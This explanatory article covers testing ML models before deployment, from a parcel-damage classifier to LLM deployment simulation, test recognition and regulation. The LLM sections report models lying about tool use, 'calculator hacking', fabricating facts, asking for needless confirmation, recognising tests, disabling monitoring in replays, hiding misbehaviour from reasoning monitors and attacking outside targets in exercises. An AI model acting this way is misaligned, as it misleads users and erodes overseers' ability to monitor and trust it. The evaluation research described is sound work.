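An average error of 3 points may be good enough for a rough forecast of accuracy, but one of 24 points makes the precision estimate nearly useless, because a model with an estimated precision of 70% could easily have a true precision of 46%. The figures for sensitivity and precision are averages over all classes, including very rare ones, for which both measures are harder to estimate. The team also combined different methods for different tasks and measures, so a company that has to choose a combination in advance may get larger errors.

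All these methods assume that a given level of confidence means the same in operation as in the test. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when the relation between input and label changes, because the model can remain confident in answers that are now wrong. The parcel model would still label a torn wrapper harmless, with the same confidence as before. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises relying on the tested model for all the evidence and adds a second, more general model. This can expose some of the first model's mistakes, but the second model has no information about the company's new definition either.

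Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in equipment, such as a new scanner. They advise users to make sure the labelling rules and the population have not changed, and to check the estimates against a small labelled sample if the shift is severe or precision matters.

### What a small labelled sample adds

A few labels from operation can answer questions that unlabelled photographs can't, however many there are. To find out why the second parcel model flags 26% of parcels, the company can open 100 randomly chosen flagged parcels. It should find about 69 damaged parcels if the share of damaged parcels has changed, and about 90 if only the mix of photographs has changed. The margins of error are 9 and 6 points respectively, so the two results are easy to tell apart.

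Labelling a random 200 live parcels also gives a direct estimate of the first model's accuracy, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is barely enough to distinguish 88% from 83%. About 10 of the 200 parcels will have torn wrappers, and if those now count as damage, the model will be wrong on all of them. Someone who looks through the errors will notice this pattern with far fewer labelled parcels than it would take to show a drop in overall accuracy.

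The company can get more from the same labels by combining them with the unlabelled photographs, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose it wants to know the share of damaged parcels, and the second model flags 26% of 10,000 live parcels. Among 200 randomly chosen parcels that staff have opened, the model also flags 26%, but only 20% are damaged. The company subtracts the 6-point excess from the figure for the full batch:

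26% + (20% − 26%) = 20%

The estimate has a margin of error of 4.4 points, compared with 5.5 points for the 200 labels alone, so it is about as precise as an estimate from 320 labels alone. The calculation doesn't assume a particular type of shift, because the labelled parcels come from operation and can be used to correct for any mistakes the model makes there.

But the 200 parcels must be a random sample of the live ones, not mainly parcels that look suspicious. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to labelled and unlabelled cases with different mixes of inputs, but this requires assumptions that a random sample avoids. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately labelled an unrepresentative sample, the cases that their classifier most confidently assigned to the new source. This check takes few labels, and if the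 model fails on those cases, the shift is probably harmful. However, the error rate among these most unusual cases is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole batch.

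## Comparing test prompts with real conversations

Suppose the parcel company also wants a chat assistant, built on a language model, to answer its customers. Nobody can list every future request, so the company needs another source of test prompts. The failures it worries about are also rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 39 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 replies would probably contain none. Unlike the camera model, a language model may also detect that it is being tested and respond differently than it would to a customer.

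### What each source of prompts can answer

Evaluators of chat models take their prompts from four main sources.

| Source | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Prompts written for the test | Can the model fail in this particular situation, even one that has never occurred? |
| Prompts on which earlier models failed | Does the new model still have known weaknesses? |
| Public chat logs | Roughly which failures are common, and how do different companies' models compare? |
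| A random sample of real traffic | How often will each failure occur if people use the model in similar ways? |

OpenAI calls the second kind of prompt "challenging prompts" and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, about 150 times its rate in real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

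The rate of unsafe answers can also rise on challenging prompts while it falls in real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. For extremism, four successive models all had a rate of 0% on the challenging prompts, while their rates in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

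Choosing prompts because a model failed on them also makes later models look better than they are. Suppose the parcel assistant has a 10% chance of giving a bad reply to each of 1,000 prompts. The company keeps the 100 or so prompts that went wrong and runs the same assistant on them again. This time about 10 fail, so the failure rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 10% although the assistant hasn't changed. Rerunning the old model before making the comparison corrects this error, but a new model still has an advantage on prompts chosen for the old model's particular weaknesses.

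### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts a new model's behaviour by having it answer conversations that users held with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
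3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

In the parcel company's version, a customer asks where a parcel is, the old assistant says it is at the depot, and the customer asks for delivery to a neighbour instead. The new assistant receives the conversation up to this point and answers the last request.

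The OpenAI study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the same grading errors could affect both, and a forecast could match the rate measured later even though both were wrong.

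The audit in step 3 is meant to find unexpected problems. The team knows of one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during this period. GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The team audited simulated GPT-5.1 replies only after the model's release, but an earlier audit would have found this behavior before release.

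For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. A failure that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in an audit of that size, with a 99.5% chance of appearing at least 10 times. The team assumed that its audit notices anything that appears 10 times, but the evidence for this comes from one fairly common behaviour. Separately, OpenAI looked for misaligned behaviour by searching past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened.

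### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the content categories that also have challenging prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses are extremism scores that stayed at 0% and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the comparison is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. With small changes included, it is 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Nine of the 13 cases are retrospective. For the other four, all from GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcome.

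Predicting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across the models. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
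| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before release. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and it tripled instead, so that forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

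A forecaster without any simulation could simply assume that every rate will stay the same. To compare the two approaches, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. For a forecast rate p and an observed rate q, the score is:

−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower (better) score than the no-change guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The study therefore gives no evidence that the simulation forecasts better overall.

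It doesn't show that the simulation is worse, either. Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average because q multiplies the first term. Leaving out just one kind, fabricated facts, would put the simulation ahead.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer than the no-change guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because a guess of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

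The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the April forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either the no-change guess or estimates based on challenging prompts. The April forecasts did beat the estimates based on challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this result as confirmation.

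### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the live system. After release, the developers can separate the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's time, and r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers conversations from its own. Then:

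forecast / real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / real rate]

The first factor measures the effect of older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the simulated environment. If they were 2 and 0.5, they would cancel out and the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This mismatch resembles training-serving skew. OpenAI has since addressed it, but the team did not test in this study whether doing so would have prevented the 21-fold error.

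Older conversations may still matter for categories with smaller errors. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. This suggests sampling the most recent traffic, although OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model acts as an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. Developers usually can't restore every outside system to its earlier state. They also can't let an untested model act on live systems, because it might cause the very damage that they want to forecast. OpenAI therefore has a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. This simulator has four aids:

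- The original session, so that a repeated command can get the same result, including any temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services.

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the opening of a session followed by a real and a simulated continuation, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

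The team tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still detect differences between simulated and real sessions. The test data came from about 120,000 sessions whose code OpenAI could fully restore, and sessions that depend more on outside systems may be harder to imitate. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

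### When the model recognises a test

Language models can recognise tests, so their replies to test prompts may not represent their behaviour in use. Sampling can't fix this, even if the prompts cover the right topics in the right proportions. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

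Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by having GPT-5.2 classify finished conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of items from traditional tests. The traditional items were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

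GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. However, GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier and the new replies in these simulated conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate model continues a conversation that another model began.

The model that wrote the earlier replies in a conversation can affect the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six. All the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with another model did not remove the effect.

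The same team tested how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. These figures measure how well a model recognizes tests when asked to, not how often it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

Newer models' written reasoning sometimes mentions a possible test unprompted, even in replays of real sessions. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The simulated continuations passed as real 42.6% of the time.

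A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. Excluding tasks where either model wrote that it might be in a test hardly changes the comparison. But a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing so. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The monitor relies on that reasoning, so Astra's count could be lower partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour.

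Some things that make a model suspect a test also occur in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* names tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them. These arouse suspicion in both real and simulated sessions, so people building a realistic simulation should not try to eliminate suspicion entirely.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tested Astra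 for deception, found that it voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Evaluators still need invented scenarios for situations that rarely or never appear in past traffic. Petri, a common tool, uses an "auditor" model to invent a situation and play the user and the tools over many turns. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of making these scenarios harder to recognise as tests.

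In the first method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks artificial in the drafts, and the auditor revises each one twice. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. In the second method, the tested model runs inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation.

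To measure realism, the team showed a copy of the tested model one complete audit and one real conversation, and counted how often it rated the audit as more realistic. Critique refinement raised this rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. On a separate set of coding scenarios, using real software raised it from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 49.5%, because OpenAI's judge compared two endings to the same real session, while the judge here compared a real conversation with an entirely invented audit.

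Realism also changed which failures the audits found, which suggests that an unrealistic test can miss some failures and exaggerate others. In the original scenarios, the auditor often stated a harmful request openly and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the refined ones, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour in the refined scenarios, largely because they no longer provoked drastic steps such as emailing a regulator.

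Critique refinement made the audits more realistic, but the refined audits of GPT-5.5 drifted further from the situation that the evaluators wanted to test. Their score for staying on topic fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Refinement also takes much more computing. When the team used a similar amount of computing for longer audits instead, the worst behaviour it found was more concerning, but the audits were less realistic.

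Audits remained recognisable even when they used ordinary tasks. The team started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared them with the original sessions. With either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 rated the audit as more realistic than the original less than 20% of the time.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Real traffic is private, so outside researchers can't check a developer's forecasts or make their own from the same data. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent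 private traffic. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less 64% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. They extended the analysis to five models and found that WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. This is better than one might expect, since the conversations are two or more years old and predate the behaviour.

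Errors for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that ratio, since the average error for the three newest models was below 3. Larger errors in these categories still make sense, because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools. An outsider could use WildChat to compare ordinary chat failures, but not to judge a coding agent.

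Outsiders also rarely see a model's private reasoning, which some graders use to tell a lie from a mistake. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, the average error for deception and similar categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 without it. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

Unlike private traffic, public logs let anyone run every company's models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Either WildChat results provide evidence about serious misalignment, or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common, minor failures. Sheahan and Carroll do not settle which. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may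 favour OpenAI's models.

### What past traffic leaves out

Even private traffic is not a random sample of all use. OpenAI replayed conversations only from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from other companies' software.

Suppose 60% of the parcel assistant's conversations come from customers who allow reuse, and the assistant misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 replies to them but in 40 of 100,000 replies to the rest. The overall rate is:

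0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 per 100,000

A perfect replay would forecast 10. The check after release would also find 10 because the same consent rule applies to it, so the forecast would look accurate. More conversations from the same customers would not reveal the gap. The company would need other information about the excluded customers, such as their complaints.

Past traffic may also differ from future traffic because people ask a more capable model to do more. Using older conversations had little effect on the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but this is reassuring only for similar changes from one model to the next. If the parcel assistant becomes able to issue refunds, customers will make requests that no old conversation contains. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

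Replaying a single reply also omits the user's reaction to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. For coding agents, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) presents a way to replay whole sessions with simulated users, based on the intentions and preferences that real users showed in the recordings. The simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for, and ignores new behaviour that the recording gives no evidence about. For example, if the real user never mentioned comments, the simulated user will not object when a new agent fills the code with them. Unfamiliar behaviour by a new model is therefore the hardest kind to test this way.

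Replaying an ordinary sample of conversations cannot reliably detect rare catastrophic failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Evaluators could measure rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, as with the leaking parcels, but only if some past conversation can trigger those failures. To test for other failures, evaluators still have to write the dangerous situation themselves, and the model may recognise it as a test.

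## Deciding whether to accept the model

The checks give the parcel company a mismatch rate for each feature, an error rate for the labels and a score for each kind of case. The company needs acceptance criteria to turn these numbers into a decision. Each criterion consists of a threshold, an owner and a consequence for missing the threshold. The company can accept the model, narrow its permitted use, collect more data, repair the test set and score the model again, or reject it.

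Whoever decides whether to accept the model has to set the criteria before seeing any results, because a manager who knows that the model scored 82% can easily find reasons why 80% is good enough. For the same reason, OpenAI registered its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The European aviation regulator also tells developers to set requirements for a checking method before they choose one.

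### Criteria for the parcel model

Thresholds should come from the work the model will do. Suppose the depots handle 10,000 parcels a day and the staff can cope with 2,000 wrong outputs, so the model needs an accuracy of at least 80%. Manual spot checks currently find about half of the damaged parcels, so the company wants the model to find at least 60%.

| Check | Threshold | Owner | Consequence of a miss |
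|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Test and live values differ in at most 1% of rows, for every feature | Data engineer | Repair the code, recompute the features, rescore |
| Label audit | At most 5% of labels wrong | Head of inspection | Relabel the test set blind, rescore |
| Accuracy, weighted to the operating mix | At least 80% | Operations director | Refuse the model |
| Sensitivity, weighted in the same way | At least 60% | Operations director | Refuse the model |
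| Accuracy in each kind of light | At least 75% | Depot manager | Narrow the permitted use |
| Leaking parcels flagged | At least 95% | Safety officer | Refuse the model as a leak check |

The sensitivity threshold rules out a model that classifies every parcel as intact. None of the owners belongs to the team that built the model, and each has to deal with the results of a wrong decision.

Every result has a margin of error, so the company also decides in advance how to interpret results. A result passes if its whole 95% interval meets the threshold and fails if the whole interval misses it. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the company collects more data once, with a sample size it has already fixed. If the result is still unclear, it counts as a failure.

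### When the average passes and a stratum fails

The company checks the features and labels before unsealing the model's scores, so that nobody knows whether a repair will help the model. Among 6,000 parcels that appear in both the test and the live tables, the depot differs for 180, or 3%. The code that builds the test set is at fault because it enters "South" whenever the field is blank. Engineers correct the code and recompute the features, and the mismatch rate falls to 0.2%.

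In the audit, 12 of the 300 labels are wrong. The result is unclear because the interval for the error rate, 2.3% to 6.9%, includes the 5% limit. Only 700 labels remain unchecked, so the head of inspection skips a second sample and asks new annotators to relabel the whole test set blind.

The company then unseals the scores. Only 100 of the 1,000 test photographs show a poorly lit parcel, so the intervals for weighted accuracy (78% to 86%) and for accuracy in poor light (61% to 79%) are wide. Each interval includes its threshold, so the company collects a second test set with 1,000 photographs in each kind of light. The table shows the results and those for 100 leaking parcels.

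| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted accuracy | 82% | 80.4% to 83.6% | 80% | Pass |
| Weighted sensitivity | 71% | 64% to 78% | 60% | Pass |
| Accuracy in good light | 90% | 88% to 92% | 75% | Pass |
| Accuracy in poor light | 70% | 67% to 73% | 75% | Fail |
| Leaking parcels flagged | 70% | 61% to 79% | 95% | Fail |

If the company had looked only at the averages, it would have put the model on every belt. In good light, the model flags 140 of 1,000 parcels, and 60 of those are damaged. In poor light, it flags 324 of 1,000, and only 52 of those are damaged. The dim belts carry 4,000 parcels a day, so staff would have received about 1,300 flags a day from those belts, and five in six would have been false.

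Under the criteria, the company narrows the model's permitted use. The model runs only where the light is at least 200 lux, and a light sensor switches it off below that. Staff still spot-check the 4,000 poorly lit parcels by hand. The company could install better lamps instead, but it would then need new test photographs, because strong lamps can cause glare on plastic bags. The depots keep whatever check for leaks they have now.

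Testing each stratum separately can also lead the company to reject a good model. Suppose a model is right on 80% of parcels in each of 20 strata, and the company tests 100 photographs per stratum and rejects any model that scores below 75% in one of them. Each stratum has about a 9% chance of scoring that low by luck, so the company would reject the model more than 80% of the time. The interval rule prevents most of these rejections but requires more photographs. Choosing a few strata in advance, based on where an error would do the most harm, also helps.

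### Repairing the test set until the model passes

Some corrections to test sets are necessary, because a company that never made any would reject good models. When physicists reviewed 250 answers that four benchmarks had marked wrong, they judged that only 12 were the model's mistakes.

Repairs that start from the model's failures, however, tend to raise the score. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the model gets 880 of 1,000 photographs right. The team reviews the 120 errors and discards 23 photographs as too blurred to judge. The model now passes, because 880 of 977 is 90.1%. Each deletion may be reasonable, but nobody looked for blurred photographs among the 880 that the model got right.

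A model that is not accurate enough can also pass if the company keeps retesting it. A model with a true accuracy of 78% has about a 7% chance of scoring 80% or more on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. If the company draws a new random test set after each failure, the model has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers which version of a model they tested, so that it can rule out opportunistic adjustments made after seeing the test data. A manufacturer that changes the study plan partway through should explain each change, classify it as major or minor, and justify any repeated test.

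The parcel company can apply the same discipline when it repairs its test set. Reviewers look for blurred photographs across the whole set without seeing the model's outputs. The company records every change, publishes the scores from before and after it, and rescores the previous model. It also keeps one test set sealed until the final decision, because a score on photographs the team has been correcting for months is no longer a clean test.

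### What a silent trial adds

In a silent trial, the model runs on live parcels while the company hides its outputs from the staff. The company can see late records, outages and how many flags arrive in the busiest hour. Because nobody acts on the outputs, they can't influence the labels, whereas live alerts may have influenced labels in the sepsis studies.

A silent trial still needs labels, and some take longer to arrive than others. An inspector notices a crushed corner within minutes, and staff who open a box know its condition the same day, but customers have 30 days to report damage. After a four-week trial, the last claims arrive on day 58. If claims come in evenly over the 30 days, the company has only 47% of them when the trial ends. Treating parcels without a claim by then as intact would count many correct flags as false alarms. The early claims may also be unrepresentative, because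 customers report a flattened box at once but may not discover a cracked vase for weeks. A flattened box is more visible to the camera than a cracked vase, so early claims would make the model look more sensitive than it is.

Staff can avoid the wait by opening boxes. If they open 50 randomly chosen, well-lit parcels a day for four weeks, they will find about 112 damaged ones among 1,400, which is enough to measure a sensitivity of 75% to within 8 points. Rare outcomes take longer to accumulate. The infection model in Michigan ran with hidden scores for a year, and only 188 infections occurred in that time.

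A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the model's outputs, because nobody sees them. In good light the model flags 75% of damaged parcels, but an inspector still has to open each flagged box and recognise the damage. If inspectors confirm 90% of the damaged parcels that the model flags, the depot catches 67.5% of all damage, compared with 50% from the old spot checks. They need to confirm about 67% to match the spot checks. More than half of the flags are false, though, so inspectors may start to pass flagged parcels without checking them properly. If they confirm only 60% of the damaged ones, the depot catches 45% of all damage, less than the spot checks did, even though the model's score is unchanged.

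The FDA similarly distinguishes a model's standalone performance from the performance of the "human-AI team". For software that helps doctors read medical images, the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, in which the same kind of user works with and without the device.

### Limited release

In a limited release, staff act on the outputs, but only in one depot or on some shifts. The company can compare these with shifts that have no model. It should randomize whole shifts rather than single parcels, because an inspector used to the flags may look less carefully at parcels without them.

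The model's outputs now affect which parcels get labelled, because staff open flagged parcels and find any damage, but send unflagged ones out unopened. The company therefore has to keep opening a random sample of unflagged parcels to estimate how many damaged ones the model misses.

The release must last much longer to choose between two similar models than to show whether a model helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 67.5% in the share of damaged parcels found, the company needs about 120 damaged parcels in each group, which means opening about 1,500 parcels per group. To have the same chance of telling apart two versions of the model that find 65% and 70%, it needs nearly 1,400 damaged parcels and 17,000 opened ones per group. Parcels from the same shift resemble each other, so the real numbers are higher.

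*It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, September 2026) describes how practitioners handle this stage, based on interviews with 13 people in Europe who had put machine-learning models into products. Two of them tested models before release for drift (gradual change in the incoming data), using samples that shifted from week to week. One of the two began with a few popular regions, then moved on to a country and finally a continent. A third participant filtered insurance claims by policy level, amount and disease to find cases the model couldn't handle reliably.

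One participant described A/B tests, which compare model variants under live conditions by giving different users different variants. The same person also used interleaving experiments, which typically mix the results of two variants in one list and record which results users choose. Shome and colleagues report that practitioners consistently said nothing replaces validation in production.

Another participant's team marked the internet traffic that no model served and retrained only on that traffic, so that earlier models' decisions would not bias the new data. The parcel company can use its shifts without a model for the same purpose. Logging isn't always possible. One participant who handled sensitive client data could not store any of it and had to rely on user feedback. That restriction would also rule out an ordinary silent trial.

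The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and social media, and interviewed them between December 2024 and March 2025. Two participants test for drift and one runs live comparisons, so these practices exist, but the interviews don't show how common they are. The study also didn't measure whether the tests caught faults that offline scores had missed.

### Binding law and guidance

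The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties on test data cover only the systems it classifies as high-risk. Training, validation and test data for these systems must fit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative", according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must also avoid errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". The page's non-binding summary omits these qualifications and calls for data that are representative and free of errors. Under the binding text, a few wrong labels do not automatically make a test set unlawful, though the provider would need to show that it had made a serious effort to find them.

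Article 10 also requires data sets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires. Developers may meet the quality requirements with a combination of data sets, so they could use a random sample alongside a second set of rare cases, such as leaking parcels.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes the duty closest to acceptance criteria, which is that providers must test a high-risk system before its release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, and they may test under real-world conditions. Neither article sets a numerical threshold, so providers have to choose and defend their own.

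These duties do not apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
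- **August 2, 2028**, for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety legislation already regulates.

A model that only sorts parcels probably falls under neither category. If the company used its outputs to rate the handlers who drop parcels, the model could become an employment system and the duties would apply.

US medical-device law is also binding, but the FDA's detailed advice on AI test data is not. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the model's developers and generally collect it at different sites from the development data. At least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers process test data only as the finished device will, and report results for subgroups, because an acceptable average can hide poor performance in one subgroup. It also asks them to describe how uncertain the reference standard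 is and how much the clinicians who set it disagreed.

Testing at new sites is appropriate for a device that a manufacturer will sell to new hospitals, but not for a parcel model that will be used only in its existing depots.

The guidance dates from January 2025, and the FDA labels it "Not for implementation". On October 2, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The final version will still be advice, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The agency has already finalised related guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. For devices built on generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper, released in August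 to seek views on topics including evaluation before release.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and covers every sector. Measure 2.3, in the copy on myctrl.tools, asks organisations to demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, lists the actions NIST suggests for this part of the framework, including setting thresholds for how representative a data set is and documenting how test conditions differ from those of use. NIST's *Manage* page then calls for an explicit decision on whether to go ahead with deployment, and notes that an AI system may not be the right solution. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0.

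### Who should judge

Developers can test a model most cheaply, and they have access that others lack, such as to the training data, which is needed to check for near-copies of the test cases. But a developer who sells the model benefits if it passes, and also chooses the test set, the measure and the cases to repair. For example, Epic's own performance figures for its first sepsis model were well above the result of the first large independent test.

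An independent tester has less reason than the developer to favour the model and can keep a test set sealed for years, but it needs access to the model. If the tester sends its photographs to the developer's servers, the developer can keep them, and the set is no longer sealed. The tester can run the model on its own machines instead, but the developer may refuse to hand it over. A tester whom developers choose and pay may also lose business after a strict verdict, which can undermine its independence. Buyers could avoid this by sharing the cost of testing.

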